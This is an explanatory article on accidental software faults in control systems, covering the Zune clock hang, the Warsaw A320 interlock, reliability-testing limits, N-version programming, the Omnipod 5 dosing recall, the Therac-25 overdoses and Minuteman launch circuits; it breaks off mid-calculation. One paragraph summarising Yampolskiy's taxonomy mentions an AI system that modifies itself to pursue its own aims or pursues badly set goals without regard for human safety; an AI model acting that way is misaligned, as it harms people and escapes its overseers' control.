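# Accidental software faults in control systems, from small medical devices to missiles and AI

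## How a software fault becomes an accident

A control system is a computer or circuit that reads sensors or commands and then moves, fires, doses or steers something. Insulin pumps, airliners, railway signals and missile batteries all contain them. Most control systems now depend on software, and programmers make mistakes. The result is usually a nuisance, but sometimes a patient gets the wrong dose or an aircraft runs off the end of a runway, even though nobody, human or machine, intended any harm.

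This subject raises two main questions. The first is whether the damage depends mainly on what a program controls or on how complicated the mistake in it is. The second is whether adding machine intelligence to a control system makes it harder to check. Answering them requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from a program small enough to work through by hand, in a device that could not hurt anyone.

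### A clock that stopped

On 31 December 2008, Zune 30 portable music players, which Microsoft had released in 2006, froze. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008), posted the same day, attributed the problem to a bug in the driver (the small program that runs one piece of hardware) for the internal clock. Owners only had to let the battery run down and wait for the new year. Other Zune models kept working. Microsoft's Q&A, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *30GB Zunes Fail at Midnight on New Years Eve* (2009), linked the fault to a part that only the Zune 30 contained. The code probably came from Freescale, which made the clock chip, though *Back to Basics*, a programmer's post that repeats this account, says only that it is plausible.

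The clock keeps the date as a count of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. The driver turns that count into a year and a day of the year. In plain words, its loop runs like this:

```
begin with year = 1980
as long as days is above 365, repeat:
    in a leap year:       if days is above 366, subtract 366 and go to the next year
    in any other year:    subtract 365 and go to the next year
```

*Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, traces the original code. Counting from 1 January 1980, the last day of 2008 is day 10,593. (The post gives 10,592, which is one too low, because the years 1980 to 2007 contain 10,227 days and 2008 adds 366.) The loop subtracts 366 for 1980, a leap year, which leaves 10,227, then 365 for 1981, which leaves 9,862, and continues until it reaches 2008 with 366 days left.

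Now 366 is above 365, so the loop goes round again. The year is a leap year, so the leap-year line applies. But 366 is not above 366, so the loop subtracts nothing and the year stays at 2008. Back at the top, both numbers are what they were a moment ago, and every later pass is the same as this one. The days on either side give no trouble:

| Date | Day count | Days left on reaching 2008 | What happens next |
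|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2008 | 10,592 | 365 | the loop ends, correctly, at day 365 |
| 31 December 2008 | 10,593 | 366 | the loop never ends |
| 1 January 2009 | 10,594 | 367 | the loop subtracts 366 and ends at day 1 of 2009 |

A Microsoft developer explains in the company's *Hello w0rld* that the player ran this code every time it started up. A date error therefore made the whole device useless for a day.

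Only one date in 1,461 triggers the fault, and none had occurred between the player's first sale in 2006 and the failure. A tester who set the clock to a few dozen random dates would very likely have seen nothing wrong. There were other ways to find the fault. A reader's comment under the CITP post notes that an automatic analysis of the code would have found a path through the loop that changes neither variable. Another reader relays a report that the same source file contained an almost identical routine without the mistake.

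The missing way out of the loop is a *fault*, or bug, which is a mistake built into a program or wired logic and present from the day somebody made it, whether or not it ever shows. A *failure* is the moment a system does something other than what it should. Every Zune 30 left the factory with the fault, and the failure came on New Year's Eve. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* reserves "failure" for things that once worked and then stopped, such as a fan blade that snaps, and argues that a program always does exactly what its designers built it to do. Most engineers use the word more widely, but design faults do differ from wear. Worn-out batteries would have disabled the Zunes one at a time, over years. A design fault is in every copy and makes each one fail when it meets the triggering input, which for all the Zunes came on 31 December.

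### When the program controls something

Suppose a controller reads a pressure gauge ten times a second and sets a valve, and its program contains a similar loop. If the loop hangs, the valve stays where the program last set it while the pressure keeps changing. The mistake is no subtler than the Zune's, but it is more dangerous because of what the software controls. Jackson makes the same point in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, where he notes that a spreadsheet program becomes safety-critical when somebody uses it to calculate radiotherapy doses. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, overdosed patients because of faults in its software.

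One defence is an *interlock*, a separate barrier, often hardware, that blocks a dangerous action whatever the program commands. On the imaginary pressure vessel, this could be a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens at a set pressure even if the computer has hung. An interlock can help even if it has faults of its own, and it helps most when it shares nothing with the program it guards against.

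Judging that the Zune's clock went wrong requires a *specification*, a statement of what it should have done. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, by test, analysis or proof. *Validation* means showing that the specification describes the right behavior. The Zune is clearly a case of missed verification, because nobody would have wanted a clock that hangs on one day every four years.

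An interlock can also contribute to an accident when its software meets its specification, as happened when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993. In Jackson's account, which he describes as simplified, the interlock was meant to keep the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. Its designers had specified that reverse thrust stay off unless the wheels were sending pulses, which would mean that they were turning and so on the ground. The aircraft slid on a film of water on the wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the software withheld reverse thrust when the pilot badly needed it. The aircraft overran the runway. Verifying the software against its specification would not have caught the error, because the specification itself treated "the wheels are turning" as equivalent to "the aircraft is on the ground".

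A *formal proof* has the same limit. It is a machine-checked mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Researchers have produced one for seL4, a *kernel* (the core of an operating system, which runs with full privileges, so a fault in it can stop the whole machine). Trying to prove the Zune's code correct would have revealed its endless loop, but the Warsaw interlock would have passed because it met its specification.

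Control systems can also cause harm for reasons other than a mistake. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by whether the cause acts before or after deployment, and the scheme fits ordinary software equally well. A saboteur on the programming team or a hacker comes under "on purpose", a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory under "environment", and a system that modifies itself and ends up pursuing its own aims under "independently". The Zune and the Warsaw interlock belong under "by mistake", which includes simple bugs in source code. That category also includes goals that designers have set badly, which a system might pursue with complete disregard for human safety, and such cases are close to those under "independently". A *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than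 from rules a programmer wrote, can fail because its goals were badly set, but it can equally fail because of an ordinary coding error in the program around it.

The code alone may not show whether a fault was an accident or an attack. One of Yampolskiy's examples of an attack is a flipped sign, plus for minus, in the formula that scores an AI system's results, so that a program meant to reduce cancer works to increase it. A tired programmer could type the same wrong sign by mistake. An attacker then looks for the conditions that trigger the fault, such as the one date in 1,461, whereas in an accident those conditions arise by chance, and it makes sense to estimate how long that will take.

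### What testing can establish

A program does the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same state. It can still have a failure rate, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, because the inputs it receives from its surroundings vary randomly. A small fraction of those inputs trigger a fault, so failures occur at irregular times, much as they do in hardware.

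Take the simplest case, in which failures arrive at a constant average rate. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−rt). Suppose the test run was clean. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the run must have been long enough that a system with rate r would have got through it with probability no higher than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

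t = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 99% confidence the numerator is about 4.6, so the system has to run without failure for about 4.6 times the average interval between failures that testers hope to rule out.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed at 99% | On a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | about 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | about 53 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million | about 5,250 years |
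| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | about 525,000 years |

The last row is the failure rate that civil aviation requires for its most critical systems, and it is less excessive than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a rate of one in a billion per hour still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

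Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that rate, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing the program along the way does not make this kind of testing practical. They took published data on a program whose chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of repair, and extended the trend. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last bug alone to show up.

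Faults that many inputs trigger appear early and get fixed, so the faults that remain rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also conclude that an observer with no prior opinion of a program, who has watched it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours before it fails. Higher confidence requires strong beliefs based on other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a good development process, a proof, and a record of similar products, and find that each adds some confidence, but that together they still fall well short of what is needed.

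Testing can still support more modest claims about reliability. Jackson estimates that a program must pass about 5,000 tests without a failure to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. That is practical for a project. If testing has already found ten bugs, the requirement rises to about 20,000 further tests without a failure, because finding bugs is evidence that more remain. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure what they class as low and moderate reliability, which covers failure rates down to one in ten million hours, although the lowest rates in that range require testing a great many copies. They also make an exception for a system that gets only one input a month. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough for even the extreme target. This doesn't work for flight controls, which take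 at least ten inputs every second.

Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their message still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but those tests are convincing only if the simulator and the method of telling right answers from wrong ones can be trusted. They also complained that others had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

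To support a claim about future use, a test must also have inputs that resemble those of future use, including the rare ones. If 1,000 Zune players had run from New Year's Day 2007 to 30 December 2008, they would have logged 17.5 million hours without a clock failure, and the formula would have put the failure rate below one in 3.8 million hours at 99% confidence. The next morning, all 1,000 would have frozen. The hours do not count as separate evidence because every player ran through the same dates.

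### Copies, versions and voting

Hardware engineers deal with unreliable parts by fitting spares. Three computers in separate boxes, with separate power supplies, rarely break down in the same hour, and if one fails, the other two outvote it. This does not protect against a design fault when all three run the same program, because they get the same input, follow the same path through the code and produce the same wrong answer.

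One improvement is to run different programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write their own programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Three programs of modest reliability, which testing can confirm, would then make an extremely reliable system. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

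*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every result with that of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

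Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with joint failures would have been about 126, a figure that follows from the published test statistic. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

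Some of the shared mistakes are understandable. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. These mistakes come from misunderstanding geometry and numerical methods, which working separately does not prevent. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with the others.

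The objections came mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They held that the process had been casual, the acceptance tests too few and the problem too small, and that UCLA's own, more disciplined experiments had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of the UCLA studies had tested for independence. Those studies counted identical faults, but a voter has to cope with programs that fail on the same input, and different faults can cause such failures. Where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs failed more often than Knight and Leveson's. UCLA's latest specification, at 64 pages, also dictated algorithms in such detail that the versions had little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics,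 John Kelly, had already run the same kind of analysis on 20 other programs and had also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question. The complaint that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, but it also applies to the UCLA experiments, and nobody had shown that professionals make more varied mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that professionals might make less varied ones. They were also careful not to overstate their results, because voting did help. On average, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, some seventeen times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on roughly one input in a million.

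Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect versions written by different teams to fail on the same inputs, even if the teams share no training or textbooks. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

Running two different programs can still help detect faults if the system has a safe state to switch to. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway installation that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. But nobody can measure how rarely the versions fail together in a system that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an analyst who took that as proof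 that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Cost used to keep most projects from using N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. These cheaper versions could still fail on the same inputs.

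## An insulin-dose calculator and the Therac-25 radiation machine

A program that calculates insulin doses can be as simple as the Zune's clock, which could not hurt anyone, but a mistake in it can give a patient a harmful dose.

The Omnipod 5, made by the American company Insulet, delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, including children as young as two. A wearable pump holds the insulin, a sensor measures glucose, and an app on a phone or handheld controller links the two. The app adjusts the background supply of insulin automatically. For a meal or a high reading, the user orders a *bolus*, a single extra dose. A calculator in the app recommends its size from the carbohydrates the user enters, recent glucose readings, the insulin still active from earlier doses and some personal settings. The user can tap the recommended figure and type a different one.

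### The missing decimal point

In 2023 users reported that the app sometimes ignored a decimal point. The calculator did not register the point if the user typed it first in an amount below one unit, according to *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

| User types | App reads | Multiple of the intended dose |
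|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 units | 1 |
| .2 | 2 units | 10 |
| .20 | 20 units | 100 |

Losing the decimal point multiplies the dose by ten for every digit typed after it. Suppose that one unit lowers an adult's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and that the user needs 0.2 units to bring a reading of 150 down to 140. Two units would bring it down to about 50. Doctors regard anything below 54 as serious hypoglycemia, in which people can become confused or pass out. If one unit also covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, the user could offset the extra 1.8 units with 18 grams of sugar, provided somebody notices in time. With 20 units, the user would need 198 grams, or about five cans of cola. The app can reduce the background insulin when glucose falls, but it can't remove a bolus once it has been delivered.

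Small children are probably at the greatest risk. A unit of insulin lowers their glucose much more than an adult's, and they are the most likely to need doses below one unit, the only doses the fault affected.

The last safeguard was the user noticing the error. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023), the company's letter to users, points out that the wrong amount appeared in the dose box, on a confirmation screen, and while the pump was running, when the user could still cancel. The app always delivered the amount on the confirmation screen, so a user who pressed START out of habit, instead of reading the "2" and going back, got ten times too much insulin.

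Insulet had received two reports of injuries, and the FDA knew of no deaths. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States. Nobody knows how many users typed ".2", saw "2" and corrected it, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the fault occurred.

They also don't explain why Insulet's tests missed the fault. The handheld controllers that Insulet supplied in the United States ran an older version of the software, 1.0.91, and did not have it. Insulet's *Field Safety Notification* (2023), a notice for British users, lists controllers running version 1.2.0 as affected. So a software update probably introduced the fault. *Alert Omnipod 5 insulin system raises dosage concerns*, on the website diabetes.co.uk, reports that some users could reproduce it by following certain steps but others never saw it. A tester who typed ".2" once and got 0.2 would have had no reason to try again.

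Insulet wrote to users on 30 November, telling them to type a zero before the decimal point and to check the amount on every screen. It released a corrected version on 7 December, and after 20 December the app stopped working for anyone who had not installed the update. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A recall does not always require users to return a device, and this one was a correction. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), only 350 of the 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 9%, were in Class I.

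Less than two years later, Insulet had to correct almost the same failure on another phone. The company's iPhone app, sold only in the United States, did not recognize the comma that many Europeans use as a decimal point. If a user had changed the phone's regional settings, 0.1 units could become 1 unit. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) records about 80,000 active users and places the recall in the middle category.

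### How many recalls are due to software

Software accounted for 24 of the 219 medical device recalls in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, or 11%, according to *Recall Index 2026 Edition 1* (2026), a count of FDA data by Sedgwick, a firm that manages recalls for manufacturers. It tied with mislabeling as the second most common cause, behind device failure, which accounted for 41. The share varies considerably. Software accounted for 31 of 236 recalls a year earlier, and it was the leading cause in the second quarter of 2025, with 44 of 251, according to an earlier Sedgwick count reported by the trade magazine 24x7.

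Over longer periods the share is a little lower. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, attributes 3,715 of 43,100 recalls, about 9%, to software-related causes of all kinds. It uses FDA records for devices that reached the market by the agency's usual route, which requires similarity to a product already on sale. *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, a count of records up to June 2026 by the industry blog MedDeviceGuide, gives 5.9%, but only for the category "software design". More software faults may be recorded under "device design" and "other", according to MedDeviceGuide.

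For devices that use machine learning, Chen and colleagues attributed 46% of recalls (75 of 162) to software. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which sorted recalls differently, put the figure at 75% (85 of 113). Many of these devices are programs that analyze medical images and have little besides software that could go wrong, whereas devices in general include things like surgical staples, which have no software. The high percentages therefore don't show that learned components are unusually faulty. Chen and colleagues' totals work out to about 18 recalls per 100 machine-learning devices, compared with 26 per 100 devices in general. This doesn't show that machine-learning devices are safer, because they are newer and have had less time to be recalled.

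### The Therac-25

An Omnipod user could see the wrong dose, but Therac-25 patients could not, and the machine's operators sometimes saw readings that were badly wrong. The Therac-25 massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, in the worst series of accidents in the 35-year history of medical accelerators. No official body investigated the whole series. Leveson and Turner pieced it together from public documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the source of most of what people know about it.

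Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with a beam of electrons. The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets swept a weak beam over a tumor near the skin. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times as strong struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which reach deeper tumors. A part called a flattener evened out the X-rays. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, it held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to come on. The main danger in such a machine is that the strong beam will reach the patient with no target or flattener in the way.

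AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had hardware interlocks against this. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the computer on those machines only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start, and gave the software much of the work that the interlocks had done. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code and reusing parts of the Therac-20's.

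AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. AECL did include the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode, presumably because of a hardware problem, and estimated it at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. Some patients survived the Therac-25 overdoses because the radiation struck smaller areas.

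| Date and hospital | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | unknown | survived with skin damage and a minor disability |
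| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 25,000 rads when AECL re-created the conditions | died of the overdose three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose |

The hospitals asked AECL for explanations from the beginning. The physicist at Marietta asked whether the beam could come on in electron mode without the magnets sweeping it, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the accident at Hamilton, the engineers could not reproduce the failure and blamed a fault in one of the microswitches that reported the turntable's position. The company changed the design and claimed that the new one was at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

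The Yakima machine received that modification in September 1985, and in December it injured a woman, who developed parallel red stripes on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital kept treating her and that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until people understood the later accidents. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company replied that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had already heard from Marietta and Hamilton.

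After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the failure. They told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient and suggested that he had received an electric shock. An outside engineering firm checked the machine and found no electrical problem. The hospital returned it to service on 7 April, and four days later it fatally injured the second man.

### Eight seconds to correct a typing error

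The first Tyler patient had come for his ninth treatment. The operator meant to type "e" for electron mode but typed "x" out of habit, because most treatments used X-rays. She noticed, moved the cursor up and changed the letter, so every value on the screen was now correct. She then pressed Return quickly through the remaining fields, a shortcut AECL had introduced after operators complained about retyping.

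The software consisted of several tasks that took turns on one small computer and communicated through shared variables. The fault lay in how they handled a change made at this moment:

1. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked the prescription as complete, even though the operator could still go back and change it.
2. One task then read the mode, which was still X-ray, chose the settings for the strong beam and began to set the machine's bending magnets. This took about eight seconds.
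3. During those seconds the task was supposed to look out for changes by the operator. It did so only while a certain flag was on, and the program cleared that flag after the first magnet, with several magnets still to go.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over. The task missed the change and kept the settings for the strong beam.
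5. A different task read the mode later, found "e", and rotated the turntable to the electron position.

When the operator turned on the beam, it had the strength used for X-rays, but the turntable had moved the target and flattener out of its path. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which AECL's documentation explained only as a dose that was either too high or too low. The patient had received an enormous overdose, but the display showed only 6 units out of 202 because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again as he was trying to get up. The video and sound links to the treatment room were not working that day.

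Testers were unlikely to find this fault unless they typed as fast as experienced operators. Someone working carefully through a test plan would take longer than eight seconds to correct an entry, and the machine would then behave properly. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised the sequence with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers reproduced it too, once he told them to type fast.

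AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to take the cap off the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA declared the machine defective and rejected AECL's letter to users as inadequate because it didn't describe the danger. Insulet's advice to type a zero first was a similar stopgap. It left the fault in place and asked users to avoid the input that triggered it, but Insulet did explain what would happen if they didn't. AECL later changed the program so that it checked for edits until it had set all the magnets.

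### A counter that returned to zero

That change did not protect the patient at Yakima in January 1987. His treatment began with the turntable in the mirror-and-lamp position, and the computer was supposed to keep the beam off until the turntable had moved.

While preparing a treatment, the program ran its set-up routine hundreds of times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable's position if Class3 was not zero. The variable only had to signal that this check was needed, so any nonzero value would have worked.

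But Class3 occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 reset it to zero, so on every 256th pass the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. The beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong position, and the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 his doctors had prescribed. AECL corrected the fault by making the program store a fixed number in Class3 instead of adding one each time.

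The arithmetic is as simple as the Zune's, but the fault is harder to find by testing because it depends on when somebody presses a button. If the timing is random, each press with the turntable out of place has a 1 in 256 chance of getting past the check. The chance of at least one failure in n presses is 1 − (255/256)^n. A tester would need about 177 presses for an even chance of seeing the fault and nearly 1,200 for a 99% chance, and few would repeat a step that often if it had worked every time.

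### The same fault on the Therac-20

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked with an older Therac-20 that students also used. Whenever a new class began, the machine started blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trouble faded as the students gained experience. When Borger heard about the Tyler accidents, he tried the same kind of editing on the Therac-20 and found that it caused the blown fuses. Its software had a related fault, which the students triggered with their erratic typing.

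Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the beam's sweep and would not let the beam turn on if something was wrong. This is much better evidence for interlocks than an engineer's opinion that one would have helped. The two machines were not identical, but their programs shared a mistake that people triggered on both. The mistake led to a blown fuse on the Therac-20 in Chicago and two deaths from the Therac-25 in Texas.

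The interlock also hid the fault. As long as the Therac-20 only blew fuses, staff replaced them, and nobody had a strong reason to suspect the program. An engineer could easily have credited the Therac-20's safety record to its software and concluded that parts of the same code would be safe in a new machine. But that record also depended on the circuits that had made the code's mistakes harmless, and AECL left them out when it reused the code. For this reason Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has a history of use.

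### Reliable software and safe systems

Leveson concludes from the accidents that reliability and safety are different properties. Software is reliable if it rarely fails, but a system is safe only if it doesn't injure people, which depends on what the rare failures do and what other protections the system has. She and Turner call the Therac-25's software highly reliable, because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and they think this record made AECL complacent.

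Suppose the machine gave an overdose in one of every 10,000 treatments. It would have had about a 60% chance of completing 5,000 test treatments without an overdose, a record that would be impressive for most software. Yet a hospital that treats 30 patients a day could expect an overdose every year or two.

The Therac-25 was arguably not very reliable. Operators saw malfunction messages constantly, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days. Nearly all were harmless pauses, so Leveson and Turner's description holds if it refers only to overdoses. But the harmless failures contributed to the overdoses, because operators got used to pressing "P" without thinking. An operator at Tyler had also understood from her training that the machine had so many safeguards that an overdose was virtually impossible. So minor failures can affect safety, even in Leveson's main example. The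 Therac-20 illustrates her distinction more clearly, since in Chicago it failed several times a week and injured no one.

The Omnipod's calculator could misread an ordinary input, so it was less reliable than the Therac-25's software in the narrow sense, but it did less harm. One reason is that insulin acts over hours and sugar counteracts it, whereas the radiation did irreversible damage within seconds. Another is that the Omnipod's confirmation screen showed the actual dose, although this was a weak interlock because it worked only if the user paid attention. Many insulin pumps also let the user set a maximum bolus. A low enough limit would stop a dose of 20 units, but an adult who takes 8 units with dinner could not set it low enough to stop a mistaken dose of 2.

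There was no good independent barrier, so the user's safety depended on the software reading the number correctly. Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability is therefore most useful where engineers can build such a barrier. Elsewhere, they may have to rely mostly on making the software reliable.

Leveson and Turner also point out that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because coding errors contributed to them. Most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation that nobody thought of. The Warsaw interlock was one such mistake. The Omnipod's missing comma looks like another, since the app's designers seem to have assumed that everyone who bought it in the United States would use American number settings.

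In 1987 AECL finally agreed to add hardware protection to the Therac-25, including a circuit that could shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that reported the turntable's position independently of the computer. At least one clinic had already added its own hardware safeguards, and AECL told it that they were unnecessary, according to a textbook passage quoted by the programming blog No Longer Set. That clinic had no accidents, but this is weak evidence for its safeguards, because AECL had installed eleven machines and all six accidents happened at four hospitals.

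In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reports that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software. When they do keep a hardware backup, software often controls it, so a programming mistake can disable the backup too.

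## The launch circuits of the Minuteman missile

The Minuteman was a nuclear missile that the United States Air Force was preparing to deploy in 1961. Its control circuits were designed to fire fifty missiles on one order, whereas a Therac-25 could injure only one patient at a time. Each missile sat in an underground silo with no crew to notice if something was wrong. Officers in a separate bunker would launch it by sending an electrical message through a buried cable.

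In July 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent the Air Force a memorandum about the missile's flexibility and safety, and the Air Force appointed a study group to examine both. James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation, who later ran NASA, chaired the group. The other members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, Caltech, the CIA and elsewhere. The group finished in two months. Its findings are in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a formerly secret document from the files of the office that was developing the missile.

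The launch circuits did not run a stored program, so no programmer had made a mistake in them. Engineers had built their behavior into wires, diodes and a small rotating switch. The circuits still followed rules, such as "if this bit is wrong, go back to the start", and an engineer can choose a bad rule as easily as a programmer can. Every copy of the circuits then contains the bad rule, so it is a design fault in the same sense as the Zune's endless loop. The main practical difference is that a fault in the circuits is harder to correct. Insulet could send its users new code within days, but the Air Force would have to alter equipment in hundreds of silos.

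### One command for fifty missiles

The Air Force planned to have 600 Minutemen, in squadrons of 50. Each squadron had five underground control centers, each with two officers on duty and ten silos. About a thousand wires ran from each center into a network covering the whole squadron. Orders to fire travelled through the same cables as routine tests and status reports. Fletcher's group compared the network to one big digital computer operating 50 missiles.

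A launch was supposed to go like this:

1. On an order from headquarters, the officers in one center turned their keys, and the equipment there generated a coded message of 56 bits (ones and zeros).
2. The message went to that center's ten silos. Each silo that accepted the message passed it on to others, so that it would reach all fifty even if an attack had cut some of the cables.
3. Electronic logic in each silo checked the message and recorded one vote for launch. It then ignored further launch messages from the same center.
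4. A message from a second center supplied the second vote. In case only one center had survived an attack, its vote alone was enough after six hours.
5. A device called the electromechanical decoder checked an 18-bit section of the message again. If every bit was right, the countdown began.

A crew could use this system to launch only the whole squadron, either all at once or with preset delays between missiles.

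A center could also send an *inhibit* message to stop a launch that another center had ordered by mistake. This put the missiles on hold but did not erase the first vote, so a single launch message from a different center would then fire them. A missile could be returned to normal only by action at its silo, and the crews at some control centers might not have known that the missiles were in this condition. Cancelling a mistaken launch therefore left the squadron closer to a real launch than it had been before the mistake. The group pointed out that the crews would be tense and waiting for an order at that time.

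The designers let a second launch message override an inhibit message because otherwise one center could stop the whole squadron from firing in a war. The group's solution was a timer that would return the missiles to normal after a short delay unless a second vote arrived. The original fault was a logic error, much like the Therac-25's handling of an edited prescription, where the machine also kept part of an earlier command after the operator had changed it.

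### Fifteen hours of electrical noise

The decoder was the last check before the countdown. Its designers made it mechanical so that it would work differently from the electronic logic before it, which is the same idea as running two different programs. Its rotor moved forward one step for each correct bit and went back to the start at the first wrong one, ready for another try.

Fletcher's engineers estimated that random electrical signals would cause the decoder to test a new sequence about every tenth of a second. At that rate, they concluded, the signals would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours.

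The estimate is easy to check. A code of 18 bits has 2^18, or 262,144, possible values, so a random sequence has a 1 in 262,144 chance of being right. That looks reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of tries. At ten tries a second, the average wait for a match is 26,214 seconds, or 7.3 hours. The chance of at least one match in n tries is

1 − (1 − 1/262,144)^n

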